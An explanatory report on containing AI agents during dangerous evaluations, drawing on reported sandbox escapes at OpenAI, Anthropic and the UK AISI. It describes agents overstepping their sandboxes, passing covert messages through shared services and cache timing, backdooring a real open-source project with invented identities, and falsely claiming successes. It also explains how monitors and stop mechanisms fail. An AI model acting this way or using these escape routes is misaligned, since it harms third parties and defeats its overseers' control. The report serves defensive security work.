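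The harness needs protection for a similar reason. METR's runner can run commands in every container it manages, and it has open internet access because it also installs packages. The agent has no direct connection to the runner, but the runner reads the agent's output, and a flaw in how it handles that output could give the agent access to the internet and the other containers. METR treats the runner as trusted. A more cautious design would limit the runner's internet access to the model service and a few package sources.

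### Credentials as routes

A credential gives whoever holds it access to systems that were closed to them before. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber intelligence agency, advises testers to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly.

OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for its package service. If one agent misuses a shared credential, responders cannot revoke it without stopping every other run that uses it, and the service's logs may not show which run was responsible. Issuing each run its own credential, which expires when the run ends, avoids both problems. It also prevents an agent from using a credential it finds in data left behind by an earlier run.

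The API key for the evaluated model should never be in the sandbox. Anthropic asks evaluators to permit one outside connection, to the model's API, and to keep the keys for it outside the environment. METR's sandboxes do not need that connection, because the runner makes all the model calls. The runner uses a short-lived token for an internal service that forwards its requests, so it does not hold a provider key either. METR's software also rejects any evaluation whose settings contain a provider key.

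Some tasks need a secret, such as a token for downloading a private dataset. In METR's system, the proxy can add the token to permitted requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent can use the token without seeing it. The tester has to restrict those requests carefully, because if a permitted address returns a copy of what it received, the agent can read the token in the reply. The agent can also do anything the token allows at the permitted addresses, so a read-only token is much safer than one with full account access.

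Testers can limit the scope of only their own credentials. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents used belonged to other people, who had exposed them publicly. Testers have to rely on the network boundary to keep a model from using credentials like these.

#### Storage that separate runs share

No run should be able to read a store that another run can write to. This takes more than making files read-only, since OpenAI's agents needed only folder names to pass messages. Evaluators can check whether anything one run does to a service becomes visible to another run. If it does, the service needs a separate copy for each run or a reset between runs.

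Agents can still have ways to communicate after shared storage is removed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI's red-team agents found a way to communicate between isolated machines by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. This is a good reason to put the most sensitive runs on separate hardware, but removing shared storage should come first because it is a far easier channel to use.

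Supporting services also need tight limits on their permissions. A logging service has to receive records from sandboxes, but it rarely needs to open connections to them or hold credentials for other systems. OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time. Anthropic has retired some shared internal services, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and required its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

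### What the restrictions cost

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's new standards took substantial engineering work and made its frontier research significantly slower and more expensive. The company had paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. The September incident stopped its main training work for almost two more weeks.

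The main drawback for individual tasks is that some software stops working. METR warns that some Java programs and remote-login tools ignore the settings that direct them to the proxy, so they cannot reach even permitted hosts. Browsers may reject the proxy's security certificate. In one METR configuration that sends all internet traffic through a proxy, a port scan shows every port as open because the proxy accepts each connection before it reaches the destination. Scanning is a basic step in many hacking tasks, so an agent there could score badly for reasons unrelated to its skill.

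Tight rules can also cause escape attempts. If a tester forgets to name a host the task needs at METR's strict level, the agent's connections fail but the software reports no error, so the task may be impossible without anyone noticing. Missing files triggered the first escape attempts at OpenAI in May. METR's advice to launch one small run before scaling up is therefore useful for security as well as convenience.

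### Air gap or cached web

Rafe Pilling of Sophos told IT Brew that the model in the July incident should have been tested in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". With a physical gap, evaluators don't have to trust any proxy, firewall rule or DNS setting between the agent and the outside world.

Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting models would require companies to station research teams at their data centres around the world. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden, particularly for one company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that disconnecting the models is harder than the public assumes, because training uses many different resources and thousands of researchers build,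 change and test the environments. The engineer still considered the sandboxing problem tractable.

These objections are strong against air-gapping a whole research programme, but weaker against air-gapping a few dangerous evaluations. A small team could run those on dedicated machines and carry the results out on physical media. However, the model would have to run inside the air gap, so the team would need to move its weights there and protect them. An outside evaluator that calls a developer's model over a network cannot have a true air gap.

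OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages that agents can search and browse without accessing live sites. Agents still have browsers, coding environments and other computer tools, but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". It has not ruled out a return to broader access or specified what improvements would justify one.

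A web cache is safe only if it never fetches anything new for the agent. If it fetches missing pages from the live web, it is a proxy to the internet. OpenAI's earlier web cache even carried requests that changed outside systems. Under the new rules, some lower-risk research workloads may still use live fetching if OpenAI approves each case, so a reviewer needs to know whether a given sandbox's cache can fetch live pages.

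The perimeter around the cache also has to be secure. The agent in the September DNS incident was already working in the offline world, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It probably made the attempt partly because the cache lacked what it needed. Any saved copy of the web has gaps, so evaluators need to check that the cache contains the answer to each task.

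Cached content seems the best default for evaluations that need the web. The agent loses access to live services and recent information, but it can still search, read and install software, which is most of what a test of skill requires. An air gap is worth the extra effort for the most dangerous tests, if the model can run inside it.

### Supervised live access and the UK AISI runs

AISI's July 2026 evaluation is the best public evidence on live access, because AISI granted that access deliberately, to make the evaluation more realistic and to let agents download tools. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs, and later catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

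Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that they occurred in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs, on five other models, had none. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against comparing the two models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. The 19 actions are also not independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort.

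That agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found a repository whose name matched the theme of the simulated network. It wrongly concluded that compromising the project would get it into the network. It invented identities to vouch for its code and sent files to real people. A member of the public spotted and reported the malicious code, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

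Live access added little to the measurement here. The target was a simulated network, so attacking a stranger's project could not have solved the task. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but an allowlist could have permitted those downloads. A proxy like METR's, which permits fetching and copying but not posting, would have let the agent read the project's code while blocking the agent's contribution, comments and file transfers.

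Open internet access also let agents in separate runs affect one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore shared writable storage that AISI did not control. This is a security problem, and it also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a later agent's result may depend partly on an earlier agent's work.

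In these runs, AISI saw an agent target real people with social engineering for the first time, which an offline test would have missed. A simulation provides weaker evidence of such behaviour because the model may recognise the simulation. But the people exposed to the risk had not agreed to take part. The result is also harder to generalise because, according to AISI, a misconfigured prompt led agents in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

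Supervision did not make up for the open connection. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI discovered it on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. On September 20, OpenAI's real-time monitoring detected the DNS activity in under 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and the run continued until someone cancelled it about two and a half hours later.

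Monitoring that only raises an alarm is too slow for live access. The monitor has to block suspicious actions before they run, as Anthropic's new classifier does in the company's internal cyber evaluations. It should also be built to do this often. If a model takes unsanctioned actions in the same share of runs as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten runs includes such an action is about 90%.

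Live access is still defensible when the ability being tested depends on services that nobody can copy. Even then, the tester can limit the agent to named hosts whose owners have agreed, and allow posting only where the task requires it. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber tests. Internet access was once standard in those tests, but staff now have to justify each grant. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

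## How red teams play the model's part

OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox before agents broke out of it in July 2026, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A test that only looked for direct connections to the internet would have found nothing wrong, because the sandbox still blocked them when an agent tried to connect on July 9. To find the route the agents took, testers would have had to attack the package service from inside a sandbox, probably for days.

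A red team plays the model's part before the evaluation begins. It starts where the agent will start, with the same tools, and tries to break a written list of security invariants. These are properties that the environment must always have, such as "no sandbox can reach the public internet".

### The steps of a test

1. Fix the threat level, including the model, its token budget, the number of runs and the components that the team assumes an attacker has already taken over.
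2. Write down the invariants, the evidence that would show each one broken, and the person who must then act.
3. Put the tester in the evaluated model's position, with the same sandbox, tools, credentials and shared services.
4. Review the configuration for mistakes.
5. Attempt a live escape.
6. Record the attempt, and every alert it sets off, where the tester cannot change the record.
7. Repair what failed, along with anything else that has the same flaw.
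8. Test again.

Teams can easily put the tester in the wrong place. A freshly built copy of the environment is convenient to attack, but it lacks whatever earlier runs left behind. A tester in a clean copy would not have found the leftover key material that OpenAI's agents used on July 19. The team therefore has to either give the copy the same old files and shared services as the original or test the original while no evaluation is running.

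The tester should also make some attempts with part of the environment broken, such as the proxy down, the package mirror empty or a required file missing. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that an internal OpenAI model probed Amazon's cloud services for a way to the internet after the proxy in its sandbox failed. OpenAI had already found that the models involved in the July incident probed their environments most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. A test in which everything works may never produce this behaviour.

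The configuration review comes before the live attempt because it is faster. A reviewer can spot an overly broad permission in a settings file within minutes, while an agent inside the sandbox might need hours to run into it. But the files may not match what is running. At METR, for example, other software can change a container's settings after METR's own templates generate them, so developers have to inspect the final version. The live attempt can also expose flaws in the software itself, which no settings file would show.

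### A worked example

Suppose a team plans 200 offline runs of a hacking benchmark. Each run has its own microVM, a budget of 50 million tokens and access to a package mirror with no outside connection. The team assumes that the agent can take over any service it can contact, as well as the machine that hosts the service. It writes down five invariants:

| Invariant | Evidence that it is broken | Who acts |
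|---|---|---|
| No sandbox, and no service that a sandbox can contact, can reach the internet | A request arrives at a decoy server outside the boundary | The network engineer cuts the cluster's outside links |
| No agent can read or change the host machine | The tester returns a random secret stored on the host | The platform engineer takes the machine out of use |
| No run can read what another run wrote | A marker planted in one run turns up in another | The owner of the shared service separates the runs |
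| No credential works outside its own run | A key from a finished run still opens a service | The access administrator revokes it and checks the others |
| A serious alert stops the run within ten minutes | The sandbox executes a command after the deadline | The responder on call shuts the run down by hand |

A second person can check each piece of evidence without relying on the tester's account. This matters because agents often claim successes they have not had, and a sandbox can look open from the inside even when the host is safe. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes a similar check. OpenAI asked agents in separate microVMs to pass each other synthetic secrets. If a secret arrives, the two sandboxes are not fully isolated, however the agents explain it.

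The invariants also need careful wording. In July, agents used the internet through the package service, which would not have broken a rule against direct connections. The first invariant in the table therefore covers services as well.

The decoy server and planted secrets can stay in place during the evaluation to serve as alarms. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research environment, along with automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

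Suppose the tester finds that the mirror keeps a list of failed package requests, which every sandbox can read. A marker from one run turns up in another, so the runs are not separate, although the other four invariants hold. The mirror's owner gives each run its own mirror, then looks for similar lists in the logging and login services. The evaluation waits in the meantime, and the team should decide before the test who has clear authority to make it wait. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

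A retest that only repeats the original attack proves little. OpenAI's rebuilt package service withstood three attempts on July 6, but agents escaped through a different flaw in it less than two days later. The person or model doing the retest should know what the team repaired and get a new budget to look for a way around it.

The size of the budget matters too. The 200 runs in this example will use up to 10 billion tokens. A single escape attempt of 2.5 million tokens is one four-thousandth of that, so the team would learn little beyond the careless mistakes in its environment.

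### Anthropic's escape test

Anthropic has published a short version of such a procedure. Since August 2026, it has asked outside cyber evaluators, among other things, to have the model they are about to evaluate test the sandbox first.

As Anthropic describes it, the model first looks for vulnerabilities by analysing the sandbox's configuration, without attacking anything. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the whole test closely. The environment has no internet access during the test, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one. Because an evaluation can involve hundreds or thousands of runs, Anthropic wants partners to probe the sandbox at length before starting the evaluation. It says it follows the same practices internally.

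The second sandbox limits the damage and also helps testers find leaks in the first. If they disconnect the environment for the escape test and reconnect it for the evaluation, they could miss a connection left open by mistake, as in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. With a second sandbox around the first, they can keep the inner sandbox's settings the same as in the evaluation and watch for traffic at the outer boundary. Any request that gets there shows that the inner sandbox is open.

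The order to stop and report is useful, but the model may ignore it, so the supervision and the outer sandbox are necessary. Stopping at the first success also leaves the deeper barriers untested. To test them, the team can start another attempt from beyond the broken barrier, for example by giving the model full control of the microVM and checking whether it can reach anything else.

Long runs are hard to supervise closely, since a single one can take 15 hours and nobody can read commands attentively for that long. A team could have an automated monitor hold suspicious commands until a person approves them, and have a person watch continuously only during the first attempts and any attempt that starts outside the inner sandbox.

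#### What Anthropic's earlier testing missed

Before the incidents, Anthropic was already using its models to probe the sandboxes that hold its training and evaluation workloads, as it has done since developing Claude Mythos Preview. In early April, its security team also started a company-wide effort to harden defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer.

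Anthropic admits that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, which can find an escape days later but cannot stop it.

This was a failure of scope. Anthropic had capable attackers and was willing to use them, but nobody had asked them to attack the environment with the open connection. Before writing any invariants, a developer should list every place where its models run with reduced safeguards, including other organisations' machines. The list will probably be harder to keep up to date than the invariants, because new evaluations start all the time.

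### Who should play the model

Human penetration testers, whom an organisation authorises to break into its systems, can investigate things that a model inside a sandbox never sees, such as why forty workloads share a credential, who approved an exception or whether the night shift knows how to stop a run. They can also judge which findings matter. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two outside researchers who had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some of its staff found flaws in its monitoring system in a pilot this summer, though their organisations have not verified the fixes.

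Human testers add little risk because they stop when told to, although they could leak the weaknesses they find. Their main limitation is that they do not behave much like the attacker. A handful of people working for a few weeks cannot reproduce the scale and speed of the July attack, and they might not think of tricks like passing messages in folder names.

An earlier model is a closer match and costs far less per attempt. The team already has records of how it behaves and can run it hundreds of times after each change to the environment. The model is well suited to finding configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws, but it can still damage shared systems or leave behind files that help a stronger model.

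An earlier model's failure to defeat an environment can give developers false confidence that a newer model will fail too. If a developer had used GPT-5.6 Sol to check an environment as hard as AISI's Zero Energy range, the developer would have approved an environment that GPT-6 Astra could defeat. An earlier model can therefore show that an environment is too weak, but it should not be the last tester before a new model's evaluation.

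The evaluated model itself has the right skills and habits, including any it picked up in training that its developers do not know about. It is also the riskiest tester, because every run includes an escape attempt by a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet. The second sandbox and small starting budgets reduce this risk, but neither removes it.

Records of the test also pose a risk if they end up in training, because a model can carry knowledge of an environment's weak points into an evaluation, as OpenAI's research model apparently did in July. Transcripts of escape tests contain a lot of this knowledge. Developers should keep them out of training data and fix the weak points before the model trains in the same environment again.

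Some models are also reluctant to do this testing, as GPT-5.2 was in SandboxEscapeBench. The red team may need to say in the prompt that the test is authorised, or use a version of the model with less safety training.

A developer can also test the environment with a model that is better at hacking than the one it plans to evaluate, an option most outside evaluators lack. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's testers in October included the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model. Using a stronger attacker gives the environment some safety margin, but the developer then has to contain that attacker during the test.

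Red teaming works best when the testers go in order of increasing risk. People should first write the invariants and test how the staff respond. An earlier model can then find the obvious mistakes, in repeated runs if necessary, so that they can be fixed before the evaluated model or a stronger one attacks the environment. Starting with the strongest model would use it on mistakes that a weaker one could find, and would take the greatest risk while the environment was at its weakest.

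### Continuous red teaming at OpenAI

An environment may pass a test one month and fail it the next, even if nobody made an obvious mistake. OpenAI explains that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from an engineer who does not realise that a change affects security. It concludes that organisations should have their own AI red teams continuously attack their security invariants.

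OpenAI's incident report of August 26 lists this under "Changes made", but most of it was still a plan. By then, OpenAI had used its own models to search critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities as part of a wider security assessment. It was carrying out initial assessments through its existing security and red-team processes while it developed tools for regular automated testing. Work on more autonomous, continuous red teaming was "underway". In its blog post of the same day, OpenAI also said it was investing in automated testing against simulated attacks.

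OpenAI published results two months later, on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It describes tests in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked the boundaries of its training and evaluation environments. Tom's Hardware reports that teams of agents worked in parallel to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. Achieving any of these goals would break an invariant.

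Some of the tests began with the inner protections already defeated. OpenAI gave an agent full control of its host machine, outside its sandbox and beyond its monitors, and checked whether it could still reach the internet. This is a good way to test outer barriers. If every attempt has to start inside the sandbox, a strong sandbox can keep testers from noticing a weak firewall for months, until a new flaw in the sandbox exposes it.

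Besides the flaws in supporting services, the agents found several ways to pass data between isolated sandboxes. In most of these tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents at the channel or given them a protocol to use, and most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. The tests show that the channels exist, which is enough to break the invariant, but they are weak evidence that an agent would find and use one during an ordinary evaluation. A team should probably first repair the routes that agents found without help.

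By November 18, OpenAI described continuous red teaming as its normal practice, with teams of its strongest models pursuing the same three goals. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company went from plan to practice in about twelve weeks. That is at least plausible, because the October tests had already used the same methods.

OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models, and argues that its safeguards will then keep up with the models' abilities. A red team made up of models does improve with every new model, while the number of skilled human testers hardly changes. But people still have to decide which reported flaws are real and fix them. If agents report flaws faster than engineers can fix them, the developer will have a growing list of ways out of its own environment. That list needs strong protection because an escaping agent could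 use it.

A permanent red team continually runs agents instructed to break out of their sandboxes. Over a year, these agents may make more serious escape attempts than all of the developer's evaluations combined, and any real escape would start in the red team's sandboxes. Those sandboxes therefore need an outer boundary at least as strong as the one around the evaluations, and the red team's agents should not share storage with anyone else's.

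Checking some invariants doesn't require AI. METR uses Kubernetes to enforce its rules on container settings and logs each refusal. When its developers update the software, they add cases to an automated test suite and run it on a disposable cluster. These checks use almost no resources and produce the same result every time, so they work better than an agent for properties that people can specify exactly.

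Even simple checks can mislead. METR's tests are skipped unless someone has connected them to a cluster, so a developer who looks only for failures could mistake a skipped test for one that passed. Teams can guard against this by occasionally breaking an invariant on purpose to see whether the check reports a failure.

### Testing the alarm and the stop

The last invariant in the worked example concerns both people and machines. An environment that an agent can eventually escape may still be safe enough if someone notices the escape and ends the run in time, so a red-team test should continue until someone has done both.

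#### The alert of June 27

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents eleven days before they started the second message board. On June 27, the day after agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took over the package service, OpenAI received an alert that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call still advised that the run did not have to stop.

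The agents first executed their own commands on the service early on June 29, so stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented that. Instead, the run continued until the service collapsed on July 4. The leaders who handled the resulting incident were unaware of the message board or did not grasp its importance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

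On June 27, the detection and investigation worked, but the decision and then the handover failed, possibly because an agent scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test, where scanning is part of the job. Responders can only tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones if they know the limits of the task. In a drill, the red team could set off the same kind of alert and see whether the person on call checks the evaluation's scope, stops the run, and tells the next shift what happened.

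#### The 30-minute rule

For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI now pages staff at any hour. It now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

It is less clear that the rule would have helped on June 27, because the responders knew the activity was real and decided to tolerate it. A rule about false positives covers that case only if responders treat a real violation as a reason to stop, however harmless it seems. OpenAI's planned list of triggers could close this gap by naming behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs. The company was still developing the list in August.

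Half an hour is also a long time, since agents were able to share a server's stolen credentials within 26 minutes in July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting a problem, so the pause may come an hour after detection. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds quickly to the alert, and says it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

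OpenAI has tested its new monitoring by replaying the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitoring detects this kind of behaviour. A replay also cannot show how people would have reacted, and people's reactions were the problem on June 27.

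The September DNS incident was a fairer test because nobody had prepared for it. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring raised it, according to Business Today, but the run continued for hours because the automatic stop failed. If the alert counted as one of the most severe, the 30-minute rule required pausing the run roughly two hours before it ended.

These times suggest that the red team should score a drill by recording when the agent crosses the boundary, when the alert goes out, when a person starts to look at it and when the last command runs. In September, OpenAI was quick to detect the problem but slow to stop it, which a single figure for response time would have hidden. The team should also hold some drills at night or at weekends, without warning the staff on call.

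#### Stopping everything

Ending one run is easier than ending every run of a model. On July 20, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. By July 23, staff reported shutting down every workload that used the internal research model's family. Six days later, they found another version from that family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too. Nobody has suggested that this version did any harm, but its discovery shows that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where the models were running.

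In August, OpenAI was developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. In a drill for such a tool, a red team could start a few harmless runs in places the responders do not know about, order a complete stop, and count the runs that continue.

METR gives its users one command that stops a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. The graceful command suits a run that is merely going badly, but the immediate one is safer if an agent may have broken out, provided that the records survive. METR also rejects any task that specifies a shutdown time of more than 30 seconds, since a task could otherwise delay its own removal indefinitely. The drill should also include a search for accounts, files and working credentials that the agent left outside the sandbox.

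Teams should also test what happens when part of the monitoring fails. In one of METR's tools, a monitor scores each tool call before it runs. If the monitor cannot score a call, it passes the call to the next approver. A human approver holds the call for review, but an automatic approver set to approve calls lets it run. A user could choose automatic approval for convenience and never learn that it lets unscored calls run when the monitor fails. A team could discover this by switching the monitor off during a harmless run.

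METR discloses one such gap in its own system. Its most locked-down microVMs halt if they lose the record of a program starting. METR has never produced this event in testing, so it does not know what would appear in the logs, and no alarm covers it. Few organisations publish details like this, and most probably have similar gaps they have not looked for.

#### Blocking before anyone decides

Anthropic uses a classifier to stop suspicious runs in its internal cyber evaluations before a person reviews them. The classifier looks for aggressive probing of the environment, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. Anthropic says that when the classifier flags one of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar system on June 27 would have stopped the run first and left the on-call staff to decide whether to restart it.

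This speed causes some false alarms. In a hacking test, an attack on the permitted target can look much like an attack on the sandbox. Each task that the classifier ends by mistake counts as a failure or drops out of the results, so too many mistakes would make a model look less capable than it is. For tests with the safeguards off, the false alarms seem acceptable, because a team can rerun a wrongly stopped task but cannot undo an attack on someone else's systems.

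A blocking classifier may end every escape attempt at the first probe, in which case the red team learns nothing about the sandbox behind it. The team therefore needs to make one set of attempts with the classifier recording but not blocking, to test the sandbox, and another with blocking on, to test whether it stops them. Someone then has to confirm that blocking is on before the evaluation starts, and the surest way is to trigger it once with a harmless request that it is supposed to block.

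## What a failed escape attempt shows

If a red team fails to escape, the sandbox may be secure or the team may not have tried often enough. If a single attempt escapes with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the escape rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, all n attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

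Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests for harmful output and finds that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. For an evaluation of 10,000 runs, the same arithmetic gives:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on escapes per run | Expected escapes in 10,000 runs at that rate | Chance of at least one |
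|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 584,000 | 0.0005% | 0.05 | 5% |

To keep the chance of any escape to 5% by testing alone, a team would need about 58 attempts with no escape for every run it plans. For about 10,000 planned runs, that is 584,000 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the attempts would cost about $98 million.

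These are upper bounds, so a sandbox with 300 clean trials may have no way out at all. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean trials cut the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but they cut the odds that it is 0.01% rather than 0.005% by less than 3%. A few hundred attempts are therefore a reasonable way to check for common failures caused by careless mistakes, such as a default password, but they provide almost no evidence about rare escapes.

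### What counts as one trial

The bound holds only for independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run one trial. A new trial has to start with nothing carried over. In an escape test, a trial is therefore a whole run, however many commands it contains. If all of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's July message board had failed, their failures would have counted as closer to one trial than to 1,200.

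Similar attempts also carry less information than varied ones. The usual correction, which is approximate, divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar attempts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.4%. Running one prompt hundreds of times is therefore a poor way to build up a record.

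A failed attempt that ends early shouldn't count as a full test of whether a model can escape. Only about one in 13 of GPT-5.2's failures in SandboxEscapeBench used the whole token budget. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* reports that when agents in the later runs crashed their own sandboxes, the median crash came 11% of the way through the transcript, so most of what they did afterward didn't test their ability to escape.

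### Why structure has to carry most of the argument

A team can get a tighter bound from the same number of attempts by testing barriers separately. Suppose it makes 300 attempts on the sandbox and 300 on the firewall, starting the firewall attempts from a machine where the sandbox has already failed, and none succeeds. If getting through one barrier makes the other no easier, the upper bound on the probability of getting through both in a single run is about 1 in 40,000. With 600 failed attempts on the environment as a whole, the bound would be 1 in 200.

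That condition matters a lot. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result by Bishop and Povyakalo showing that separate tests gain nothing if the barriers may fail together in any way. The bound is then 1 in 200 again. Since one model attacks both barriers with the same skills, the right figure probably lies between the two bounds.

The value of a clean record also depends on how much progress agents keep after a failure. An agent might face four barriers in a row that each stop 99 attempts in 100. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of getting through all four within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1.8%.

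Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this reasoning to a published evaluation in which a model failed ten runs at each of four stages of a dangerous task. They calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. It could make 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but 10 if it keeps its progress. To allow a million attempts with a limit of 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean test results if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if the model keeps it.

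OpenAI's agents kept their progress by leaving notes and tools for one another. Giving every run fresh storage prevents this, and also lets the same clean test support a much stronger claim. The calculation still assumes that an agent the testers place at a later stage does no worse than one that gets there by itself, and that agents don't improve from one attempt to the next.

Testing alone still can't establish very low escape rates. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical ceiling and calculates that even that many trials without a failure can't halve the odds of an elevated failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The 5% target in the table requires a rate of about 5 in a million. Kaur concludes that for rates this low, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests.

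For an evaluation environment, most of that evidence has to come from structural limits, such as a connection that doesn't exist or a credential that never enters the sandbox. These limits hold for any number of runs, and an engineer can check them by inspecting the environment.

A structural claim that no escape route exists can also be wrong, as OpenAI discovered in September when it found that its DNS service forwarded queries to the outside. A single escape by the red team disproves the claim. Testing is much better at finding such mistakes than at showing that none are left.

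### Checking the tester with planted weaknesses

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed the five hardest scenarios of SandboxEscapeBench, but Claude Mythos Preview solved them a few months later. The earlier results covered only two models on a small budget, and five failed attempts per scenario could not rule out a success rate of 45%.

The researchers had built a way out into each of those sandboxes. Nobody knows whether a real sandbox has one, so 25 failures in a row could look like evidence that it is secure. A team can learn how much its tester's failures mean by planting weaknesses in a copy of the environment and counting how many the tester finds.

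Kaur calls for the same kind of check, a positive control, in tests for harmful output, using a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Kaur argues that without that number, nobody can judge how far to trust a test that finds no dangerous ability.

Suppose a tester finds a share q of the planted weaknesses, and a secret on the host rules out false claims of success. A failed escape attempt then multiplies the odds that a similar weakness exists by 1 − q. If the probability of such a weakness starts at 50%, a failed attempt by a tester that finds 90% of the planted weaknesses lowers it to about 9%. GPT-5's success rate on the middle level of SandboxEscapeBench was 40%, and a failed attempt by a tester with that rate lowers the probability only to about 38%.

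A few planted weaknesses give only a rough estimate of q. By the same arithmetic as before, a tester that finds ten out of ten could still be missing about a quarter of such weaknesses. The planted weaknesses should be new, because a model may have read about published ones in training. Some should take many steps to exploit. The team also has to check that the tester used the planted route rather than another one. CAISI found that models reviewing transcripts became significantly more reliable at this kind of check when they had the intended solution to compare with.

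The main limitation is that people can plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of, so the share of planted weaknesses the tester finds does not show how well the tester would detect other kinds.

Using several testers helps if they miss different weaknesses. Two testers that each miss 20% of weaknesses will both miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Comparing which planted weaknesses each tester misses shows how much their misses overlap. Two models from one developer probably overlap a lot, so a model from another company, or a human tester, should find more of the weaknesses that the first model misses.

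### Changes and unknown flaws

When no escape attempt succeeds, the result applies only to the configuration tested, on the date of the test. Keeping it current would require retesting after every change, and 300 long attempts are too many to run for each edit to a settings file.

A workable schedule is to run the automated checks after every change, a short escape test after any change to the boundary or a shared service, and the full test before a new model arrives. Failed escape attempts from before a change should count towards the new total only if the change clearly can't affect containment.

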